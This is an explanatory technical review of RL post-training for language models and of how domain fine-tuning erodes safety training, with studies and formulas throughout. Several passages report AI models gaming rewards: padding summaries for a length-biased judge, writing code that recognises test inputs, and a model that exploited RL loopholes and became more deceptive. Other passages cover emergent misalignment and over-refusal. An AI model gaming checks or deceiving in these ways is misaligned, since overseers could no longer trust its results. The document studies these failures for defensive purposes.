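A policy's entropy falls as it concentrates on fewer responses. Some of this is intended, since a model that has learned the right answer should give it more often. It becomes a problem when the policy settles on one way of answering before it has found a good one. If the policy gives the same wrong answer 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight responses will contain only that answer and provide no learning signal for GRPO.

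GRPO tends to speed up this concentration, since it reinforces common correct answers more often than rare ones. Clipping adds to the effect. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96 before clipping stops its contribution, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Even if every batch raised the rare token's probability to the limit, it would take 22 batches to reach 0.5.

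DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.8, which reduces the 22 batches to 16. CISPO, the loss that gave Bridgewater one of its larger gains, limits a token's weight but continues to train on it. An unusual token that begins a better line of reasoning therefore still affects training after its ratio passes the limit.

The usual warning sign is a steep drop in entropy while the reward is still rising. Repetitive text and a growing share of groups with identical rewards appear at the same time or soon after. Microsoft (2026) described one remedy in a February post on its developer blog about training a model to use software tools. Its engineers set a floor for entropy and applied a KL penalty only when entropy dropped below it. A constant entropy bonus would reward randomness throughout training, even when the policy was already varied enough.

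The engineers also changed the order of the rewards. For the first 30 percent of training, they rewarded only what a program could check, such as the syntax of a tool call, and then gradually added judgements of response quality. When this warm-up lasted 10 percent of training, the policy specialised before the quality judgements became informative, while 50 percent was too conservative. They chose 30 percent by trial and error, so another project would probably need a different figure.

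### Stale responses

Responses vary greatly in length. If a system waits for the longest one before each update, most of its GPUs sit idle. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by generating responses and updating the model at the same time, but the model then trains on text written by an older version of itself. As a result, the ratios start further from 1, some tokens are already past the clipping limits, and the advantages measure how the older policy performed.

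Song and colleagues measured how much staleness standard GRPO can tolerate. They copied the current weights to the generating model only once every *S* updates and tried many combinations of *S* and learning rate η. At *S* = 16, for instance, responses are on average 7.5 updates old. Sweeps on Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters produced two approximate rules:

$$\eta_{\text{max}} \propto \frac{1}{S} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{collapse}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}$$

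The first rule gives the highest learning rate at which a run stays stable. If a model tolerates a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ when it synchronises every 4 updates, it should tolerate about 1 × 10⁻⁶ when it synchronises every 16. The second rule applies to runs that collapse. If a run collapses after 500 updates, halving the learning rate delays the collapse to about 1,000 updates, unless the lower rate makes the run stable.

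This makes short trials risky for an automated tuning system. In a trial of 800 updates at the lower rate, the reward would rise steadily, and the system might choose those settings for a run of 5,000 updates. Song and colleagues point out that a longer period of improvement is not evidence that the instability has gone.

They attribute the two rules to feedback. Stale responses don't reflect the most recent updates, so the error they introduce can push the weights further in the same direction. When *S* and η are small, noise breaks up this drift. Above a threshold, the drift sustains itself from one synchronisation to the next. Optimisers such as Adam keep the size of each step roughly constant, so the weights move a similar distance for each unit of learning rate until they leave the region where GRPO's approximations hold. The explanation depends on several assumptions about how the drift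 persists, and the experiments used a constant learning rate, whereas many real runs vary it.

The same analysis suggests that the warning may come late, because successive gradients can look almost unrelated for most of an unstable run and line up only shortly before it fails. The safest remedy is to synchronise more often or lower the learning rate in proportion to *S*, then test the settings for as long as the real run will last. ScaleRL, a recipe from a large study of RL training, limits how old a response may be, measured in updates.

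Other methods correct for staleness instead. *COPC* (2026) adjusts both the advantages and the policy update. On an information-search task, it remained stable while most other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training. Without the advantage adjustment, its performance also dropped sharply near the end. On AIME 2025, its results were similar at staleness settings of 8 and 64, and it ran about 1.7 times as fast per step as PPO that waits for every response.

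*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) limits the very large weights that stale responses can receive. With Qwen3 models, this method outperformed both ordinary GRPO and other asynchronous training methods, including in a simulation where longer responses arrived later.

### Two programs, two probabilities

Responses can be off-policy even when the latest weights generated them. Most RL systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

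The differences can compound. If the training program makes every token 1.001 times as likely as the generating program does, the ratio for a 4,000-token response is $1.001^{4000}$, or about 54, and a correction based on the whole response would give that response 54 times its normal weight. This is the worst case for errors of that size, because they are all in the same direction. If they were independent and equally likely to be up or down, the ratio would usually be within about 6 percent of 1.

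Large errors on single tokens are often more damaging. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio *k* for one token as

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

Here *p* is the probability in the training program, and ε measures the disagreement between the two programs on a log-odds scale. If $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$, *k* is only 1.02 for a token with *p* = 0.99 but 2.8 for one with *p* = 0.1, so the same disagreement changes the weight of an unlikely token far more.

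Multiplying each token's gradient by *k* corrects the mismatch exactly, on average. But a few huge ratios can dominate the update. In one model after RL, Yu and colleagues calculated that the upper bound on the error of the gradient estimate was more than 20 times higher with the exact correction than with no correction. Practical methods therefore accept some bias in return for less noise:

| Method | What it does to the mismatch |
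|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | Caps *k* at a fixed value |
| IcePop | Ignores tokens whose *k* falls outside a fixed range |
| KPop | Ignores tokens on which the two programs' probabilities diverge too far |
| Calibrated importance sampling (CIS) | Caps *k* at a value that is lower for more confident tokens |
| FP16 training | Reduces rounding differences between the programs |
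| Routing replay | Makes both programs use the same parts of a mixture-of-experts model |

Yu and colleagues' own method, CIS, replaces *k* with the smaller of *k* and $1 + \lambda(1-p)$. With λ = 1, the caps are 1.9 for the unlikely token in the example and 1.01 for the confident one, so CIS lowers *k* for both. A fixed cap of 2 would lower it only for the unlikely token, and would not affect the confident one until $e^{\varepsilon}$ exceeded 101.

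CIS had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models. It needed one adjustment, a minimum width for the cap, because for very confident tokens the cap came so close to 1 that it was trimming rounding errors in the stored probabilities. Without that minimum, the average score in one test fell from 34.78 to 29.02.

Switching to FP16 is a simpler remedy. Developers usually train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a very wide range of numbers but keeps few digits of each. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but it covers a narrower range with eight times the precision. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues (2025) with showing that using FP16 in both programs can reduce collapses. Because FP16's range is narrower, very small gradients can round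 to zero, so developers normally have to scale them up during training.

*Beyond Precision* (2026), cited in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026), instead treats the mismatch as an optimisation problem that a simple learning-rate schedule can fix. That would fit Song's results for stale responses, where the learning rate determined how much of the same kind of error a run could tolerate. *The Mirage* itself argues that developers should aim to improve the policy in the generating program, because that is the one people will use.

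A developer can monitor this problem with little overhead by recording the probability both programs assign to each sampled token. A rise in the number of extreme ratios between the two probabilities is a reason to stop and investigate, even if the reward still looks good.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Each expert is either used or skipped, so when two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can make the generating program select one and the training program the other. The token then passes through different weights in the two programs, and the difference affects every later layer.

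Yu and colleagues compared such a model with an ordinary dense one. In the dense model, the disagreements were small and looked like rounding error. Most were small in the mixture-of-experts model too, but a few were extremely large, and these became more common as the programs chose different experts in more layers. A recipe that is stable on a dense model may therefore collapse on a mixture-of-experts model, even if nothing else changes.

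Routing replay attacks the cause by recording the experts that the generating program chose and using them again in training. GSPO, from the team that develops the Qwen models, changes the ratio instead. It computes one ratio for the whole response and takes the geometric mean over its tokens:

$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 10 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is 1.002, so the single disagreement hardly affects the update. The earlier response with 4,000 ratios of 1.001 gets a weight of 1.001 rather than 54. However, GSPO clips a response as a whole, so it can't reject one bad token and keep the others.

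### Over-optimised rewards

A run can be numerically stable and still produce a worse model. Suppose a hospital trains a model to write discharge summaries, and the reward is a score from a judge model that rates longer text slightly higher. Early in training, the summaries become more complete and the score rises. Later, there is nothing useful left to add, but the score keeps rising because the summaries get longer. This is reward over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking.

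The underlying difficulty, Microsoft's engineers write in their February post, is that a single reward compresses many aspects of behaviour into one number, and training improves whichever aspect is easiest to score. The warning sign is a reward that rises while an independent measure of quality stays flat or falls. Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications, now creates an evaluation job automatically when RL fine-tuning starts. The developer can read the prompts, responses and grades at each checkpoint, and stop a run whose grader is rewarding the wrong thing.

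Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in RL make a given trait more common. If the framework works in ordinary development, a hospital could use it to find out whether summaries were getting longer because the judge gave higher scores for length itself or because longer summaries contained more of the required facts.

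### What the KL penalty does

The last term of the GRPO objective, β KL(π‖π₀), limits how far the model can move in pursuit of reward. Its effect has an exact description. Ignoring clipping, the policy that maximises the average reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this policy into the objective, which becomes

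$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*.

If 40 percent of the starting model's answers are right and a right answer earns 1, the best policy at β = 1 gives the right answer with probability 0.4*e*/(0.4*e* + 0.6), or 64 percent. At β = 0.5 the figure is 83 percent. The penalty is much more restrictive when right answers are rare at the start:

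| β | Right answers if 40% were right at the start | Right answers if 0.01% were right at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 69% |

Two right answers with the same reward keep their original proportions, because the formula multiplies both by the same factor. The penalty therefore preserves variety among right answers, which GRPO tends to lose without it.

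The formula also shows how suddenly over-optimisation can set in. Suppose the judge gives 1 point to a good summary, which the starting model writes 40 percent of the time, and 0 to a bad one. It gives 2 points to any response containing an odd phrase, which the starting model writes once in a million responses. The best policy uses the phrase in about 5 percent of its responses at β = 0.1 and in 99.9 percent at β = 0.05. Real training may never sample the phrase and so never reach this optimum, but a longer run is more likely to sample it.

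### Keeping or dropping the penalty

The argument for dropping the penalty is strongest when a program checks the answers, because the reward can't exceed 1 and so no strange response can outscore a correct one. The penalty also holds back learning on questions where the starting model is usually wrong, and it requires an extra pass through that model for every response. DAPO omits it. Shenfeld's and Chen's groups found little forgetting without it in most of their experiments. In Kumar's work on medical images, the penalty made the worst loss smaller in one model and larger in another.

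However, automated checks can have loopholes. A model might pass a set of software tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs, and it would receive the same reward as for a real solution. The penalty keeps the two kinds of response in their original ratio, which helps only if real solutions were more common initially.

Keeping the penalty can also make training faster. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* trained robot-control models using PPO, with and without a penalty for moving away from a model trained on demonstrations. After a million steps, the penalised model succeeded in 77 percent of unfamiliar situations, compared with 64 percent for plain PPO, which needed two million steps to reach 77 percent. The penalty stayed at full strength for the first 100,000 steps, then declined to zero by step 300,000, so it guided early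 learning without limiting the final policy.

Part of that gain must come from the reference model, which had learned from 2,000 demonstrations that plain PPO never used. But starting PPO from that model without a penalty gave only 69 percent, so the demonstrations alone don't explain the result. The penalty also ran from the reference to the new policy, the reverse of the usual direction in GRPO.

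Bridgewater kept a penalty but let its reference model improve during training. When the team removed that component from the full recipe, accuracy fell from 84.7 to 72.4 percent, slightly below plain GRPO's 73.5 percent. Removing the interleaved batches gave 72.2 percent, and removing the CISPO loss gave 74.6 percent. The three drops total about 35 points, but the full recipe gained only 11 over plain GRPO. The components evidently depend on one another, so copying only one may bring little benefit.

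Whether to use a penalty depends mainly on the reward. Training with a learned judge requires a penalty or some other limit, because the policy can find responses that the judge overrates. Starting without a penalty is reasonable if the reward comes from a reliable automatic check, the model is already right fairly often, and someone measures its other abilities. A penalty that fades out is a sensible compromise when early training is unstable.

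### The Brainstacks failure

Brainstacks, which trains separate sets of adapters for each domain and then freezes them, shows how one unstable run can damage later ones. Abu Ayyash followed SFT on programming with GRPO, rewarding code that ran and passed its tests. The loss rose to about 28 million, and the run corrupted the programming adapters. Each later domain's adapters were trained on top of the earlier ones, so the damage carried over to all of them.

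Abu Ayyash doesn't identify the cause. GRPO's formula allows losses of that size because, when a token in a wrong answer becomes more likely, clipping doesn't limit its probability ratio. Freezing the adapters made the consequences worse because later training couldn't correct them.

After the failure, Abu Ayyash added an automatic safeguard. It saves the adapters whenever the loss on held-out data improves, and restores the best saved version if that loss jumps or does not improve for four checks in a row. He also decided to finish SFT for every domain before trying RL again. The safeguard later worked on Gemma 3 12B. When the held-out loss for a second set of chat adapters rose from 1.02 to 2.64 at the first check, the system stopped training and restored the earlier weights.

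That was an SFT run, so nobody has shown that the safeguard would have saved the GRPO run. It should catch any failure that sharply raises the held-out loss. It would probably miss reward over-optimisation, because the model can learn to score well with a flawed grader while its loss on ordinary text hardly changes.

### When RL adds something after SFT

Avoiding collapse is only worthwhile if RL can improve the model. In August 2026, Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* compared results after SFT on structured-output tasks of controlled difficulty, and concluded that room for improvement is not enough. One possible reason is that a group of answers gives no training signal when all of them are wrong. A model that is right 2 percent of the time has 98 points left to gain, but 85 percent of its groups of eight contain no right answer. Almost every group is useful to a model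 that is right half the time, even though it has less to gain.

RL can also add nothing when the model's best behaviour is already better than its typical behaviour. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026) reports a controlled test on a small agent that does tasks on web pages. After SFT, the agent did better when it always chose its most likely action than when it sampled actions according to their probabilities. GRPO can improve only the sampled behaviour, which never overtook the agent's existing performance when choosing its most likely action. In a pilot on tasks where RL had added nothing, training on an expert's demonstrations raised the base model's score by 30 points. The study covers one benchmark and one family of models.

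SFT and RL can also teach different parts of a task. *Dissecting Post-Training* found that SFT was better at teaching a model the layout and formatting rules of scanned documents, while RL was better at correcting the text, tables and formulas in them. A hospital could similarly use SFT to teach the template for its summaries and then RL to make their contents more accurate, if it could score accuracy reliably.

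ThinkingBox, a Microsoft project that tests AI agents on office tasks, shows what RL can do when the prompts suit it. Jaloza (2026), in *ThinkingBox*, presents its method of training on the same check that the benchmark uses, which inspects the state of a database after the agent has finished. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary by a Korean developer community, the team first ran Qwen3.8-27B several times on each candidate task and kept 187 on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. It then trained the model with GRPO for 50 steps and ran it 20 times on each of 507 other tasks:

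| Result | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks completed in all 20 runs | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks completed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The number of tasks the model completed every time nearly tripled, while the number it could complete at all fell slightly, by seven. That drop could be chance, but it fits the pattern in Noukhovitch's results, where RL mostly strengthened what the model could already do. PyTorchKR also notes that the project's blog post describes the test tasks as coming from different domains than the training tasks, whereas its code repository lists the same domains for both. The results may therefore not show much about how well the training carries over to new kinds of work. For a hospital with one well-defined task, the gain in reliability could still be worth more than the occasional successes the model lost.

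## How domain fine-tuning weakens safety training, and what preserves it

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that training on harmless, widely used datasets made models less safe, though training on harmful datasets reduced safety more. By then OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta had released its Llama models for anyone to adapt. Qi's group concluded that even a model with perfect safety training may not stay safe after a customer fine-tunes it.

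Three years later, measurements of the effect still differ widely, even for the same model and similar data. In the study described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 0.3 percent of harmful requests after training on medical exam questions from MedQA. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) trained the instruction-tuned version of that model on MedQA with LoRA, and it complied with 33 to 38 percent, depending on the benchmark. Only one of their three benchmarks relies on trick wording, so harder prompts are unlikely to explain the gap. The learning rate, the number of training passes and the form of the training answers could all contribute. A hospital that trains a model on medical questions therefore has to measure the risk on that model rather than rely on published figures.

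### Losses in published models

Most experiments fine-tune a model in the laboratory and then test one kind of safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested models that other people had already published on the sharing site Hugging Face. In November 2026 they compared 20 of these with the official instruction-tuned models of the same families, using 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks. They measured how well each model refused harmful requests, refused to help with cyberattacks, answered harmless requests (a model that declines them is over-refusing) and did on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the average loss in points, so a negative number is an improvement:

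| Family | Models | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | −1.4 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

General ability declined most in three of the four families, and over-refusal worsened most in the other. The average loss on harmful requests was small or absent, but the averages combine models that improved with models that got worse. Among the small Llama models, the change ranged from a gain of 6.2 points to a loss of 17.5. One Qwen model, tuned for function calling, scored 18.5 points better on harmful requests and 29.7 points worse on harmless ones, so it had probably begun to refuse more requests of both kinds. Testing only harmful requests would have made this look like an improvement in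 safety training.

The sample does not represent ordinary fine-tuning well, because it includes some models whose makers deliberately weakened the refusals and one Llama base model that had not yet been instruction-tuned. Without that base model, the average loss in the small Llama family falls from 4.9 to 3.1 points on harmful requests and from 4.8 to 0.6 on cyberattacks. The loss in general ability hardly changes, from 9.5 to 9.0.

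The general ability scores are also unreliable, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little. The small Llama models averaged 7.3 out of 100, although guessing on the multiple-choice half of the test alone would have earned about 12.5. Many of their answers were probably in the wrong format. Three AI judges graded the responses, and all three agreed on only 22.4 percent of them.

### Safety training that persisted

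Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, reported that AI agents kept 84 percent of their gains from safety training after being trained for helpfulness. This seems to conflict with findings that fine-tuning weakens safety training.

The experiment used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools and another model scores its safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's prescribed dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose.

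Plaut had expected the models to start out safe and to become less so. But all 19 open-weight models in the initial tests tended to act before they had enough information. Plaut therefore trained four of the models for safety first and then for helpfulness, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) with LoRA, and calculated

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{helpful}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{helpful}}}$$

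$S_{\text{both}}$ is the safety score after both stages, $S_{\text{safe}}$ the score after safety training alone, and $S_{\text{helpful}}$ the score after helpfulness training alone. If those scores were 2.34, 2.5 and 1.5, persistence would be 0.84/1.0, or 84 percent. Individual models ranged from 64 to 105 percent. In the reverse order, only 4 to 11 percent of the gains from helpfulness training persisted on average after safety training.

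Plaut's finding doesn't contradict the research on refusals, because it concerns a different kind of safety. Training on everyday instruction data teaches a model to answer whatever it is asked, which conflicts directly with refusing. An agent that checks a dose before entering it can still complete the task, so helpfulness training is less likely to remove that habit. The use of agents doesn't explain the difference, since Plaut cites studies in which helpfulness training made search agents less likely to refuse harmful requests.

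Both of Plaut's training stages used the same set of tasks, whereas a hospital's fine-tuning data may contain nothing that resembles the original safety training. DPO also penalises departures from the model it starts with, which in the second stage was the safety-trained model, but Plaut points out that the first stage had the same kind of penalty and still changed the models a great deal.

A less encouraging explanation is that the second stage taught the models too little to disturb their safety training, since it raised helpfulness only slightly. Plaut considers this unlikely but hasn't ruled it out. The study covers only one benchmark, one training method and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It gives a hospital reason to train an agent to check before acting, but little assurance that the agent's refusals will last.

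### Why harmless data weakens refusals

When two objectives share weights, an update for one can damage the other, but that alone doesn't explain why refusals are so fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) summarises two earlier explanations. The first is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. These tokens usually determine whether the model refuses, so a response that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Almost every fine-tuning example opens with an answer, so fine-tuning may act directly on these tokens. The second explanation is that safety behaviour depends on a small share of the weights, so an update that changes those weights can have a large effect on safety even if it changes the model very little overall.

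Wang and colleagues made one copy of a model safer and other copies less safe, and treated the change in each copy's weights as a direction. They then fine-tuned three models on everyday instructions and measured how far the weights moved along each direction throughout training. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily along the unsafe directions and hardly at all along the safe one.

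Safety often declined slowly at first, then suddenly. As Qwen3-8B moved 6 units along the unsafe directions, its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The model then moved more slowly, but its score dropped below 1. Wang and colleagues compare this to leaving a basin in which the model tolerates small changes. A safety test halfway through such a run would have given little warning. This is a particular concern for automated systems that continue from their best model so far, as GPT-5.4 usually did on PostTrainBench, because the movement accumulates from round to round.

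One possible reason harmless data can move a model in an unsafe direction is that the unsafe copies had learned a general habit of complying, which everyday instructions also teach. This would fit the earlier study in which instruction data caused far more damage than MedQA. It fits Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's results less well, since their model complied with about as many harmful requests after fine-tuning on MedQA as after fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset.

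The same measurements can help a developer screen training data. Wang and colleagues score each example by how closely the update it would cause aligns with an unsafe direction, minus how closely that update aligns with the safe direction. They sorted an instruction dataset by this score and trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples from each of five risk levels. The model trained on the riskiest examples complied with 71.3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 2.6 percent for the model trained on the least risky. Scores computed on the 8-billion-parameter model also worked for a 32-billion-parameter model, which complied with 28.9 percent of harmful requests after training on the riskiest examples and 2.0 percent after training on the least risky. A hospital could use such scores to drop risky examples that look innocent to a reader, although Wang and colleagues tested the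 method only on general instruction data.

Fine-tuning also changes a model's internal activations. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri identified a small set of directions that lead the original model to refuse. During one run, the model's activations along those directions on harmful prompts weakened by 32 percent, while its compliance with harmful requests rose from 7 to 41 percent. The connection was less close in the published models that Han and Takahashi examined. One of them, Sushi-Coder, had almost the same refusal direction as its official counterpart but did 13.5 points worse on harmful requests. Internal measurements may help explain a loss of safety, but they can't yet replace testing the model's responses.

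### Emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals do harm when someone makes a harmful request, but some fine-tuned models also misbehave in response to ordinary ones. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark published in November, treats emergent misalignment as a separate failure from the loss of refusals. It measures eight kinds of misconduct and compares each model with a control trained on matching harmless data.

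The kind of harmful behavior seems to depend on the training data. According to earlier work that the benchmark's paper cites, models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make harmful recommendations. A medical dataset full of wrong answers would be closer to the second case. But the experiments use deliberately bad examples, so they don't show what a few accidental errors would do.

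Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mainly at the largest sizes. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), but found that superficial features of the data strongly influenced it. They also tested reports that a little good data quickly reverses the damage. Most of the apparent recovery disappeared when they controlled for response length, so an automated test could register a change in length as a recovery.

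The cause is still in dispute. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by how much they contributed to misaligned behavior, and three of the top five locations were the same in every misaligned model. This suggests that different kinds of bad data affect some of the same components. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the activations that particular questions produced before fine-tuning to predict how badly a model would answer them afterward. A developer might use this to choose the test questions most likely to reveal damage. The team also tried several learning schedules, but found none that kept the model better aligned while teaching it the narrow task equally well.

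RL can have a similar effect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to exploit loopholes in programming tasks during RL also became more deceptive in other situations. Anthropic had first taught the model about such loopholes, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training. It does suggest that an automated system that rewards a model for passing a flawed test could make the model less safe as well as bad at the task.

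The available remedies are only partly effective. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which three mitigations reduced the misconduct, but particular prompts brought some of it back. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, stopping training early removed the problem in one model but hid it in another.

### Safety training that anticipates fine-tuning

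Most defences require the person doing the fine-tuning to take precautions. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the original developer's safety training. Its method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), aims to produce a model that would still earn a high safety reward after someone else fine-tuned it.

The developer can't know what the later training will be. FRPO therefore considers every policy *Q* within an average KL divergence ρ of the trained policy π, and maximises the reward of the worst one:

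$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\min_{Q:\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\,\le\,\rho}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big]$$

Nobody could check all these policies one by one, but the worst has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results, which is the formula for the KL penalty with the sign of the reward reversed. Here λ is a positive number that gets smaller as ρ gets larger. For a fixed λ, and leaving out the KL penalty, the developer then only has to maximise

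$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

Suppose one model earns a reward of 0.8 for every response, and another earns 1 for 80 percent of its responses and 0 for the rest. Both average 0.8, so they are equally good under GRPO's objective. With λ = 0.2, FRPO's objective is still 0.8 for the first model but only 0.32 for the second. Later training could easily make the second model's zero-reward responses more common, whereas the first model has none. When λ is large, FRPO's objective is close to the average reward minus the variance divided by 2λ, and as λ grows without limit, FRPO becomes GRPO.

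To choose λ, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how far models usually diverge from their starting point during fine-tuning. In most runs the divergence stayed within 0.3 nats per token, and beyond that the models stopped being helpful. For divergences between 0.02 and 0.3, the theory suggests a λ between about 0.09 and 0.35, and 0.2 worked well in practice.

Researchers used either FRPO or GRPO to give safety training to a Mistral model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on everyday instructions or school mathematics. Afterwards, the models trained with FRPO refused more harmful requests than those trained with GRPO. Both groups learned the new task about equally well, with the Mistral models scoring 56.2 and 55.5 percent in mathematics. But FRPO only slowed the loss of safety, and the Mistral model's refusals still declined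 sharply after mathematics training.

FRPO also protects abilities other than safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a model on mathematics until it scored 73 percent on a standard test, then fine-tuned it on programming. Its mathematics score fell to 42.3 percent after GRPO and to 64.5 percent after FRPO, while the programming scores were 62.5 and 62.4.

FRPO takes no more computation than GRPO, but a hospital can benefit only if the model's original developer used FRPO. The hospital's training also has to keep the model within the distance the developer planned for.

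### Limiting the share of failures

A hospital can also constrain its own training run. The simplest way is to limit the average loss of safety, but a low average can hide serious failures. Suppose the hospital has 100 harmful requests, each with a suitable refusal, and measures how far the log-probability of each refusal falls during training. If 90 don't change and 10 fall by 1 nat, the average fall is 0.1 nats, but the model has become 2.7 times less likely to give each of those 10 refusals.

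Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, therefore limit the share of examples that get much worse. This is a chance constraint. Write $\Delta_i$ for the fall in log-probability on example *i*. At most a share α of the *n* examples may fall by more than τ:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

$\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, at most 5 of the 100 refusals may become much less likely, so the run in the example fails.

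A count changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each 1 or 0 with a ramp that is never lower, $\max(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0)$. With their values of β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the ramp simplifies to $10\max(\Delta_i, 0)$. The constraint then requires the average fall to stay below 0.005, with gains counted as zero so that they cannot cancel losses on other examples. This guarantees the 5 percent limit but is much stricter, and it again limits an average rather than a count. The experiments therefore test the value of a very strict safety limit more than the value of counting failures.

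At each step, the method leaves the ordinary update alone if it respects the constraint, and otherwise makes the smallest correction that will:

$$d = -\nabla L - \lambda^{*}\,\nabla g, \qquad \lambda^{*} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{-\nabla g \cdot \nabla L + \kappa g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)$$

*L* is the training loss, *g* is the amount by which the model exceeds the safety limit, and κ controls how strongly the method reacts. In the earlier model with two weights, the task gradient is (1, 1) and the safety gradient is (1, −2). If *g* is zero, an ordinary step in the direction (−1, −1) would break the limit. The formula gives λ* = 0.2 and a direction of (−1.2, −0.6), which leaves *g* unchanged. At a learning rate of 0.1, the task loss falls by 0.18 instead of 0.20.

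All of the experiments used training data that contained harmful examples, from 5 to 50 percent of the amount of task data. The results for Qwen3.5-4B on school mathematics at the 50 percent level, in percent, were:

| Stage or method | Harmful responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 43.0 | 28.0 |
| After extra safety training | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| Then ordinary SFT | 63.7 | 63.3 |
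| Then SafeGrad, which adjusts conflicting gradients | 49.5 | 54.2 |
| Then SafeLoRA, which corrects the adapter afterwards | 35.8 | 13.5 |
| Then the chance constraint | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The chance constraint kept harmful responses near their level after safety training, but the model ended no better at mathematics than the released version. The constraint reduced performance much less on an easier task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The constrained model scored 95.7 percent on that task, compared with 97.3 percent for ordinary SFT, and 34.0 percent of its responses were harmful, compared with 54.6 percent. A hospital's harmless data might conflict less with the constraint, but Entesari and Fazlyab didn't test this.

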